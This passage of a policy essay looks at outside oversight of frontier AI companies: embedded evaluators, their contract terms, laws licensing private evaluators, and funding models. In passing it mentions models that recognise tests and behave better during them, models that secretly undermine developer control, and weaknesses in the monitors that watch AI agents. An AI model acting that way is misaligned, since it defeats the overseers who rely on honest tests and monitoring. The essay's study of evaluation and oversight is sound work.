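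Changes to an institute's mandate need similar care. Both the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's Labour government, seven months after taking office, replaced it with "security" and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A narrower mandate can help a small staff do better work, but it is worrying if the institute drops a subject just as its findings on it embarrass a minister or an important company.

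Both changes were easy because neither institute had a law of its own to protect it. By contrast, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees Britain's official statistics, has answered to Parliament instead of a minister since 2008, to make it harder for governments to interfere with figures they dislike. Parliament could put AISI on a similar footing, with a director on a fixed term, a multi-year budget and the right to publish without a minister's consent. These protections would not have prevented the White House's request in September. To prevent that, Parliament would have to make testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, and accept that some companies might release their models there late or not at all.

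## Placing outside evaluators inside the companies

The White House could interrupt AISI's work in September because the institute tests models that the companies send to it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually with nearly the same access as its staff. The company still decides whom to let in, but embedded evaluators can examine unfinished models, internal records and working habits that testers outside the company rarely see.

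### What testing a finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release and put questions to it over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. Companies use their models internally long before release, and some of the worst dangers may arise then, as they did at Hugging Face. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work itself.

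Suppose a company's AI agents set off 500 warnings a week, and the two employees who read them don't work at weekends, so nobody looks at Saturday's warnings until Monday. An evaluator working inside the company could learn this by asking, while one who only questioned the finished model could spend a year without finding out.

Two early trials suggest that embedding evaluators works, at least on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how an employee of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. The employee tested some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

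In the other trial, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how the company had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was inadequate. But they could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

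Preparing material for outside evaluators can also expose problems. When Anthropic reviewed its 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July, it found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed some that the first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not had to send METR the files.

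Companies have reason to hesitate, because evaluators in the building may overhear trade secrets and a court could order them to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues point out that only companies that invite scrutiny take these risks. Embedding can improve security, though, because evaluators work on the company's own devices. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and the theft of a key for an unreleased model would be much more serious.

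Evaluators who spend months alongside a team may also grow friendly with it and interpret its ambiguous results more favorably. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally moves them within seven years. An organization overseeing AI companies could rotate its evaluators every year or so, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

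Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses have long worked on site. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for example, get a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. They have a legal right to be there, whereas AI evaluators need the company's permission.

### From the September pledges to the November contracts

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

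The White House accord that followed involved more companies but committed them to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as covering auditors as well as evaluators, so a company could keep it by hiring a conventional auditor who never gets the access an employee has.

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Four days later OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says the principles include giving the company time to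 fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, provided there is a deadline.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six evaluators can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese account of the announcement, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They also have company hardware and a place to work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

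A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly undermine their developers' control. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR has also provisionally agreed to test the company's internal monitoring again.

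In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge. OpenAI said the agreements were part of keeping its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can keep the accord and still break the stronger pledge.

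### How the terms compare

The Apollo details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these contracts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Whether models subvert control in training, tests or internal use | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work |
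| Team | Six people | Six people | Number not announced |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, data and staff | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
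| Staff interviews | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to staff | Approved staff, with limits on publishing what they say | Not among the published terms |
| How it ends | Anthropic could withdraw its voluntary commitment | It expires | It expires, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

Apollo's pilot amounts to 2 person-years of work, or one of the 48 assessments a year in the earlier staffing estimate.

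The rules on interviews may limit Apollo more than the size of its team does. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a serious warning. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

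Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where such a record might be. She also said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

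The financial arrangements differ a lot. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, devices and desks. METR has long had a policy of not charging AI companies for evaluations. By contrast, Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion alongside Anthropic, the company it is evaluating. Since December 2025 the two have also had a joint business group that helps Accenture's clients use Anthropic's models, so a report that put those clients off Anthropic would hurt both companies.

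Apollo also has a smaller interest, because it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's safeguards miss dangerous behaviour, the finding will also help advertise Watcher. Apollo's published norms require it to recuse anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, but recusal can't remove an interest that the whole organisation shares.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an overseer. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in its favour, but OpenAI could still try to buy it later.

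No law yet requires a frontier company to host embedded evaluators, so a company can decline to renew a contract. Transluce is particularly exposed to this because it will be writing its first report while it and OpenAI settle the details of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027, including how much access Transluce gets.

### The contracts and the five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, before any of the OpenAI contracts existed. The letter's five conditions can now serve as a checklist.

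| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | Largely met by METR, but not by Accenture | Met by Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Largely met | Partly met, since all four work on alignment and safeguards |
| Open methods, findings and terms | Partly met | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation | Unproven | Unproven |
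| Access equal to that of senior staff | Close to met for METR | Not met |

OpenAI fails the condition on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge the refusals.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models goes further than the limited redactions the letter allows, because it covers every result, sensitive or not. The incident at Hugging Face involved internal models, so the ban covers the kind of model the public has most reason to worry about. OpenAI does meet another part of the openness condition, because Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

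It is hard to judge how well evaluators are protected from retaliation until one has seriously embarrassed its host company. The letter calls for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Encouragingly, OpenAI engaged METR again after METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident. But an evaluator that knows its contract ends in six weeks can feel pressure even if nobody threatens it.

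Evaluators have accepted less access than they asked for. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in September, and Apollo argued later that month that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Both agreed to weaker terms in November. They presumably judged that limited access was better than none, and they have been open about the limits. But OpenAI can now say it has embedded evaluators, which reduces the pressure on it to offer more. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if several of them refused to start without a minimum level of access, but a company could probably find someone less demanding.

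### What METR was willing to publish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its team moved in. In its October review, it considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

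They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR had read the internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's report and done under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions, which reflects well on both of them. But a veto makes a series of reviews hard to interpret, because readers see only the ones the company allowed. If a company blocked the two most negative of an evaluator's ten reviews, the other eight would look reassuring.

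METR had far more access for the next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment's main result, which AP (2026) reported on 5 November, was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But this time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

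The report based on greater access had more missing from it, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that they can't publish. Readers could check much of the reasoning in a review of a published report, but for much of the November assessment they have to trust METR's judgement.

The access still revealed something the public wouldn't otherwise have known. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in the public version of its August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

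In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government deciding when to intervene would want to know that, because a company has a reason to interpret its thresholds in its own favor.

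After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what METR had thought before the company responded.

### Whether METR can be a real check

Gyges argued in September that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's socially, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can take away their access.

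METR has disclosed the friendships itself. It would presumably answer the charge that they make it too lenient by pointing to its published work, since few friends would call each other's reports far from adequate. That work is good evidence against the charge, but not conclusive, because nobody knows whether evaluators without friends at Anthropic would have used stronger words or examined different things. Only a second team from another background could find out.

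The objection that there are too few evaluators is easier to quantify. METR has six people at a company with 5,300 employees. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If each of the six evaluators read 100 transcripts every working day, reading the flagged ones would take about 61 years. They therefore depend on AI to do most of the reading, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, for the second stage of its search.

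A small team doesn't have to read everything, though. Financial auditors check samples, and one person from METR found several weaknesses in three weeks. METR staff argued some years ago that companies' reluctance to share information limited them more than the size of their team did. That was a fair argument when companies shared little, but it is weaker now that one company has let an outside evaluator in.

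The most serious problem is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR's defenders can say that it would announce the withdrawal, and that Anthropic would look as if it had something to hide. This would probably deter Anthropic from throwing METR out, but it would do less to prevent a gradual loss of access. Anthropic could answer requests more slowly, or start a new project in a part of the company that METR can't see, and METR might not know what it was missing.

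An evaluator is also limited by having to take some of what a company says on trust. When METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, it had to assume that Anthropic had given many of its answers in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a company's attempts to cheat. METR had earlier corrected people who called it an auditor, saying it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

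Gyges is therefore right that METR can't restrain a company determined to deceive it, and METR has no power to stop a release. But it has already shown that it can correct a company's public account of itself, which is useful. Stronger oversight would require access that a company can't revoke, which only a law is likely to provide.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute involving METR.

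OpenAI first explained the dismissals on 1 October, saying the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what the information was.

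The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in public posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

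Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help an evaluator could still send it a file he had no permission to share. It would matter a lot whether the file contained a trade secret with no bearing on the incident, or evidence that OpenAI would have preferred METR not to see. An independent reviewer could read the messages and publish a short finding without revealing the information itself.

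The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever the reviewer found. Their stock-based pay gives them a lot to lose, so an engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator has a strong reason to say nothing. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

One advantage of Apollo's list of approved staff is that people on it know they have permission to talk. But the company chooses the list, and the person who noticed a problem may not be on it. A better contract would let any employee discuss the subject of the assessment with the evaluators, name the few topics that are off limits, and require the company to send any disciplinary case about such a conversation to the board's safety committee before acting.

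### Warning signs in an embedded evaluator's report

A reader can spot many weaknesses in an embedded evaluator's report without any technical knowledge.

- The report lists the access that the evaluators had, but not what they asked for and didn't get.
- It contains no interviews, or the company chose everyone the evaluators spoke to.
- The main conclusion rests on redacted evidence, and the evaluators don't explain how much difference the redactions make.
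- The evaluators call the risk low because current models aren't capable enough to do much harm. That reassurance may expire with the next model, whereas one based on tested safeguards could last longer.
- The company quotes the conclusion and leaves out the criticism. In METR's October review, "the risk is low" and "far from adequate" belong together.
- The findings cover only released models, although the company's worst incidents involved internal ones.
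- The evaluators are negotiating their next contract with the company, or hope to sell it a product.
- Months pass between the end of the assessment and the report, with no published deadline for the company to fix problems.
- The company gives a critical evaluator less to look at next time, or replaces it with a friendlier one.

Readers can apply the list to Transluce's first report when it comes out. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch nine out of ten cases of deception in the released models it examined. That finding would help a business decide whether to buy one of those models, but a regulator couldn't learn from it whether the tests work on the more capable models that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce's contract doesn't allow it to publish that answer.

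## Licensing private evaluators and deciding who pays them

OpenAI can keep that answer private because only a contract governs Transluce's work. Several American states and some members of Congress want laws to govern such work instead. Most of their plans rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private evaluators approved by a public authority. An IVO with a legal right to see a company's records would be much harder to shut out than today's embedded evaluators, who work under voluntary contracts. But California, Illinois and the main federal bill all let the company choose and pay its evaluator, an arrangement that has failed badly in other industries.

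### What approval and a finding would cover

Kalkar and colleagues describe how IVOs could work. A designation body, which could be a government agency or a nonprofit, decides who qualifies. It reviews each applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and security, and any approval covers only particular kinds of work. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms couldn't assess a model's hacking abilities. The designation body does no evaluations itself, because it would then be supervising its own competitors.

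Before testing starts, the IVO files a plan that names the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. This makes it harder to drop an awkward test later. If the company objects to handing over a record, an arbitrator decides. If the record never arrives, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company might pass by withholding damaging records.

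A finding applies only to the version, uses and conditions that the IVO examined. Suppose an IVO finds that an AI tutor rarely gives 12-year-olds a wrong answer in maths. That finding wouldn't cover the same model when it drafts legal letters, or next month's version of the tutor. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so some findings will be out of date soon after publication. Marketing departments will want to reduce every finding to "independently verified", so the public statement on each evaluation would have to specify the version, uses and conditions it covers.

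To keep its approval, an IVO would have to let the designation body inspect some of its evaluations. The body would choose some at random, and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An IVO that had drawn an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the work at its own expense. An IVO that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new assignments and could lose its approval.

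### Which laws compel an evaluation

| Law or bill | Status | Must a company have an evaluation? | Protection for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, in effect from January 2027 | No | Pay can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the conclusions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, audits start in January 2028 | Yes, once a year for large developers | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result |
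| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | No | The state selects up to five IVOs for a pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | Yes, at least every six months for very large developers | An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry |

California's law is the least compulsory of these. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, so there may be no approved IVOs before then. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses. The company's main incentive to take part is that if someone sues it over harm from its AI, having had an audit to an approved standard is relevant to the case, though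 not conclusive. Connecticut's pilot similarly offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has published the safety framework that the law requires and followed it. Because the company writes the framework itself, it could pass by promising little and doing what it promised.

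The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It would go further by also requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safety framework is good enough. The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't tone it down first. It would assess internal use of models as well as released models.

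If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The company could ask for a hearing, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Lutnick's order against Fable 5 had no expiry date.

The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and it leaves that judgment to IVOs. This is a serious flaw because a private firm, hired by the company, would have to weigh the chance of new medicines against the chance of mass deaths. That is a political decision, which an elected legislature or a public regulator should make. The IVO could instead answer a narrower question, such as how often a safeguard fails when skilled people attack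 it.

An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This gives it a strong reason to search carefully for faults, but also to list every conceivable one in every report, which would make it hard for officials to pick out the serious ones. Victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue an IVO except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Small evaluators may need that protection, since one large claim would bankrupt them, but it leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

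LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers. Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

### Why the issuer-pays model fails

None of the bans on result-based pay stops a client from replacing an IVO after a bad report. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying it $5 million a year, and finds that one client's safeguards don't work. That client must pay this year's fee whatever the report contains, but it can hire someone else next year, and the IVO would then lose half its income. The IVO's managers can foresee this, so they may feel pressure even if the client never threatens them.

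Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen when companies choose who evaluates them. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed a high rating to sell them to cautious investors. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore competed to please the banks, while the investors who relied on the ratings had no say. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day and later downgraded 83% of them.

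The US government had officially designated these credit rating agencies, and financial rules required many investors to hold highly rated securities. This guaranteed demand for ratings without making them accurate. Licensing AI evaluators could also guarantee demand without ensuring accuracy if the law requires companies to buy an assessment but lets them choose a lenient evaluator.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, lists "competitive incentives" as one advantage of IVOs. Competition is useful if evaluators compete to find more faults or find them faster. But when the inspected company chooses its evaluator, they will probably compete on price and how little trouble they cause the company.

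The problem is worse when an evaluator also sells consulting to the company it evaluates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for IVOs, so that an evaluator couldn't find a weakness and then charge the company to fix it.

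### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published their results in 2013.

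They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, which they picked at random, got a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements. Auditors knew about these checks but couldn't predict where they would happen.
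4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeat readings.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the real share at 59%. The false readings tended to cluster just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers to let plants pass.

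Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors inspected plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. This is strong evidence that the old system, rather than a shortage of honest auditors, caused most of the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. The experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system got the first three changes together.

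### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, so taking the choice of evaluator away from the company should help in AI too. It would probably help less with honest mistakes. Many auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers, but there is no public evidence that AI evaluators do this. They are more likely to show bias in which tests they run and how they describe the results.

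Repeat checks are also harder in AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model because one gave it better tools or more time. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat did, the evaluators would have a reason to copy that team's methods, and both teams might then miss the same danger. It would be safer to reward evaluators for finding flaws that an examiner had planted, and to use repeat checks mainly for matters of fact, such as whether a monitoring system covered all the company's internal agents in March.

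Random assignment also works better when there are many evaluators and they differ from one another. Suppose ten organisations are qualified to assess a company and four have conflicts of interest. The administrator can still draw one of the other six at random, but if five of those six share staff, donors and beliefs about AI, the draw will do little to change what the evaluator looks for.

A simpler lesson from Gujarat is to check whether results cluster just below a limit, which readers can do without a new institution. If one company's models repeatedly score slightly under the thresholds at which it has promised stricter safeguards, someone should repeat those tests first.

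Finally, Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator received the reports and could punish the plants. More honest reports about AI would have less effect if they reached only the company.

### How a pooled fund would work

Many companies pay into a pooled fund, and an administrator spends the money on evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed such a fund for AI in July 2025, and Kalkar and colleagues have since worked out more of the details. The fund would run in five steps.

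1. A law makes every company above a certain size pay a levy in advance. Larger companies, and those whose systems take more work to assess, pay more.
2. An administrator receives the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators have a role in governing it. A public body approves its budget, and outside accountants audit it every year.
3. The administrator invites qualified IVOs to submit plans for each assessment. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules first rejects plans that aren't good enough, and only then compares prices. It can choose among the rest by competition or by rotation. The company can object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
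4. The administrator pays for completed stages of work, such as the end of data collection. It pays the same whether the evaluator finds ten faults or none.
5. It keeps a separate reserve for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Written rules specify when to use the reserve, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block a repeat test.

Kalkar and colleagues would set up three more accounts, one for public reports, one for running costs, and one for shared methods and new evaluators. They would also withhold evaluators' findings from the administrator so that it can't favour evaluators who write reassuring reports. The administrator would still receive the designation body's quality reviews so that it can avoid weak evaluators.

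Koivula and Tlaie would also require each evaluator to hand a company over to another evaluator after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. Some overlap between the old and new teams would make the change easier.

Neither the three laws nor the bill's provisions on IVOs create such a fund. The bill lets the Commerce Department order a repeat assessment to validate an IVO's findings, which is close to Gujarat's repeat checks. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. If it found that they weren't, Congress could add a fund later, though by then the IVOs and their clients would have an interest in keeping the existing system.

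### Four precedents

| Institution | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator or reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, by law | The regulator picks which audits to inspect, but companies still choose their auditors | It checks the auditors without removing their reason to please clients |
| US drug review | Drug companies, through fees | The Food and Drug Administration | Companies help negotiate the terms of the fees |
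| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The board, with its own members | It depends on Meta for new money |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | Committees separate from the funders | Funders could stop paying |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, is the best precedent for the levy. Companies that don't pay face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" for AI. But public companies still hire their own auditors, and in 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but inspections have not solved the problem of weak audits.

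Drug review separates payment from the choice of reviewer more completely. Since 1992, companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs, but they can't choose a more lenient reviewer. In return for the fees, the Food and Drug Administration agreed to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI fund should therefore not let the companies that pay for it negotiate how fast the evaluators work.

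Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. This protects members from sudden dismissal, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust from time to time. An AI company could fund an evaluator through a similar trust without waiting for a law, which would be a clear improvement on paying the evaluator year by year.

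The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and another reviews the results. In 2000 a reanalysis for the institute confirmed earlier findings that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution die sooner. Vehicle makers probably didn't want that result, which suggests that an industry can fund research with unwelcome findings if it doesn't control the work.

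### What the levy would cost

In the staffing estimate's example, evaluating six companies with eight assessments each required 96 person-years of work a year. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, that would cost $38.4 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI could pay for evaluating all six companies with about 0.08% of that revenue.

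The $400,000 covers little beyond an evaluator's pay and benefits for the time spent on assessments. The table adds other costs.

| What the fund pays for | Cost per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 96 person-years at $400,000 | $38.4 million | 0.08% |
| The same, with a fifth of assessments repeated | $46.1 million | 0.09% |
| 192 staff at $635,000, including computing and training | $121.9 million | 0.24% |
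| Ten companies assessed every quarter, at $400,000 per person-year | $128 million | 0.26% |

The fund would also have to pay for the administrator, the public reports and the designation body's inspections. If these raised the cost of the most expensive example by half, the total would be $192 million, which is less than 0.4% of one company's revenue. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, so the industry can afford independent evaluation.

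Koivula and Tlaie would set the levy at 0.05% of what each company invests in general-purpose AI. They calculated that a leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American corporation. Six such companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million. The levy would grow automatically as companies invested more, but it would shrink if they cut spending during a downturn, when they may also be tempted to cut safety staff. The fund should therefore save some money in good years.

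### Objections to licensing

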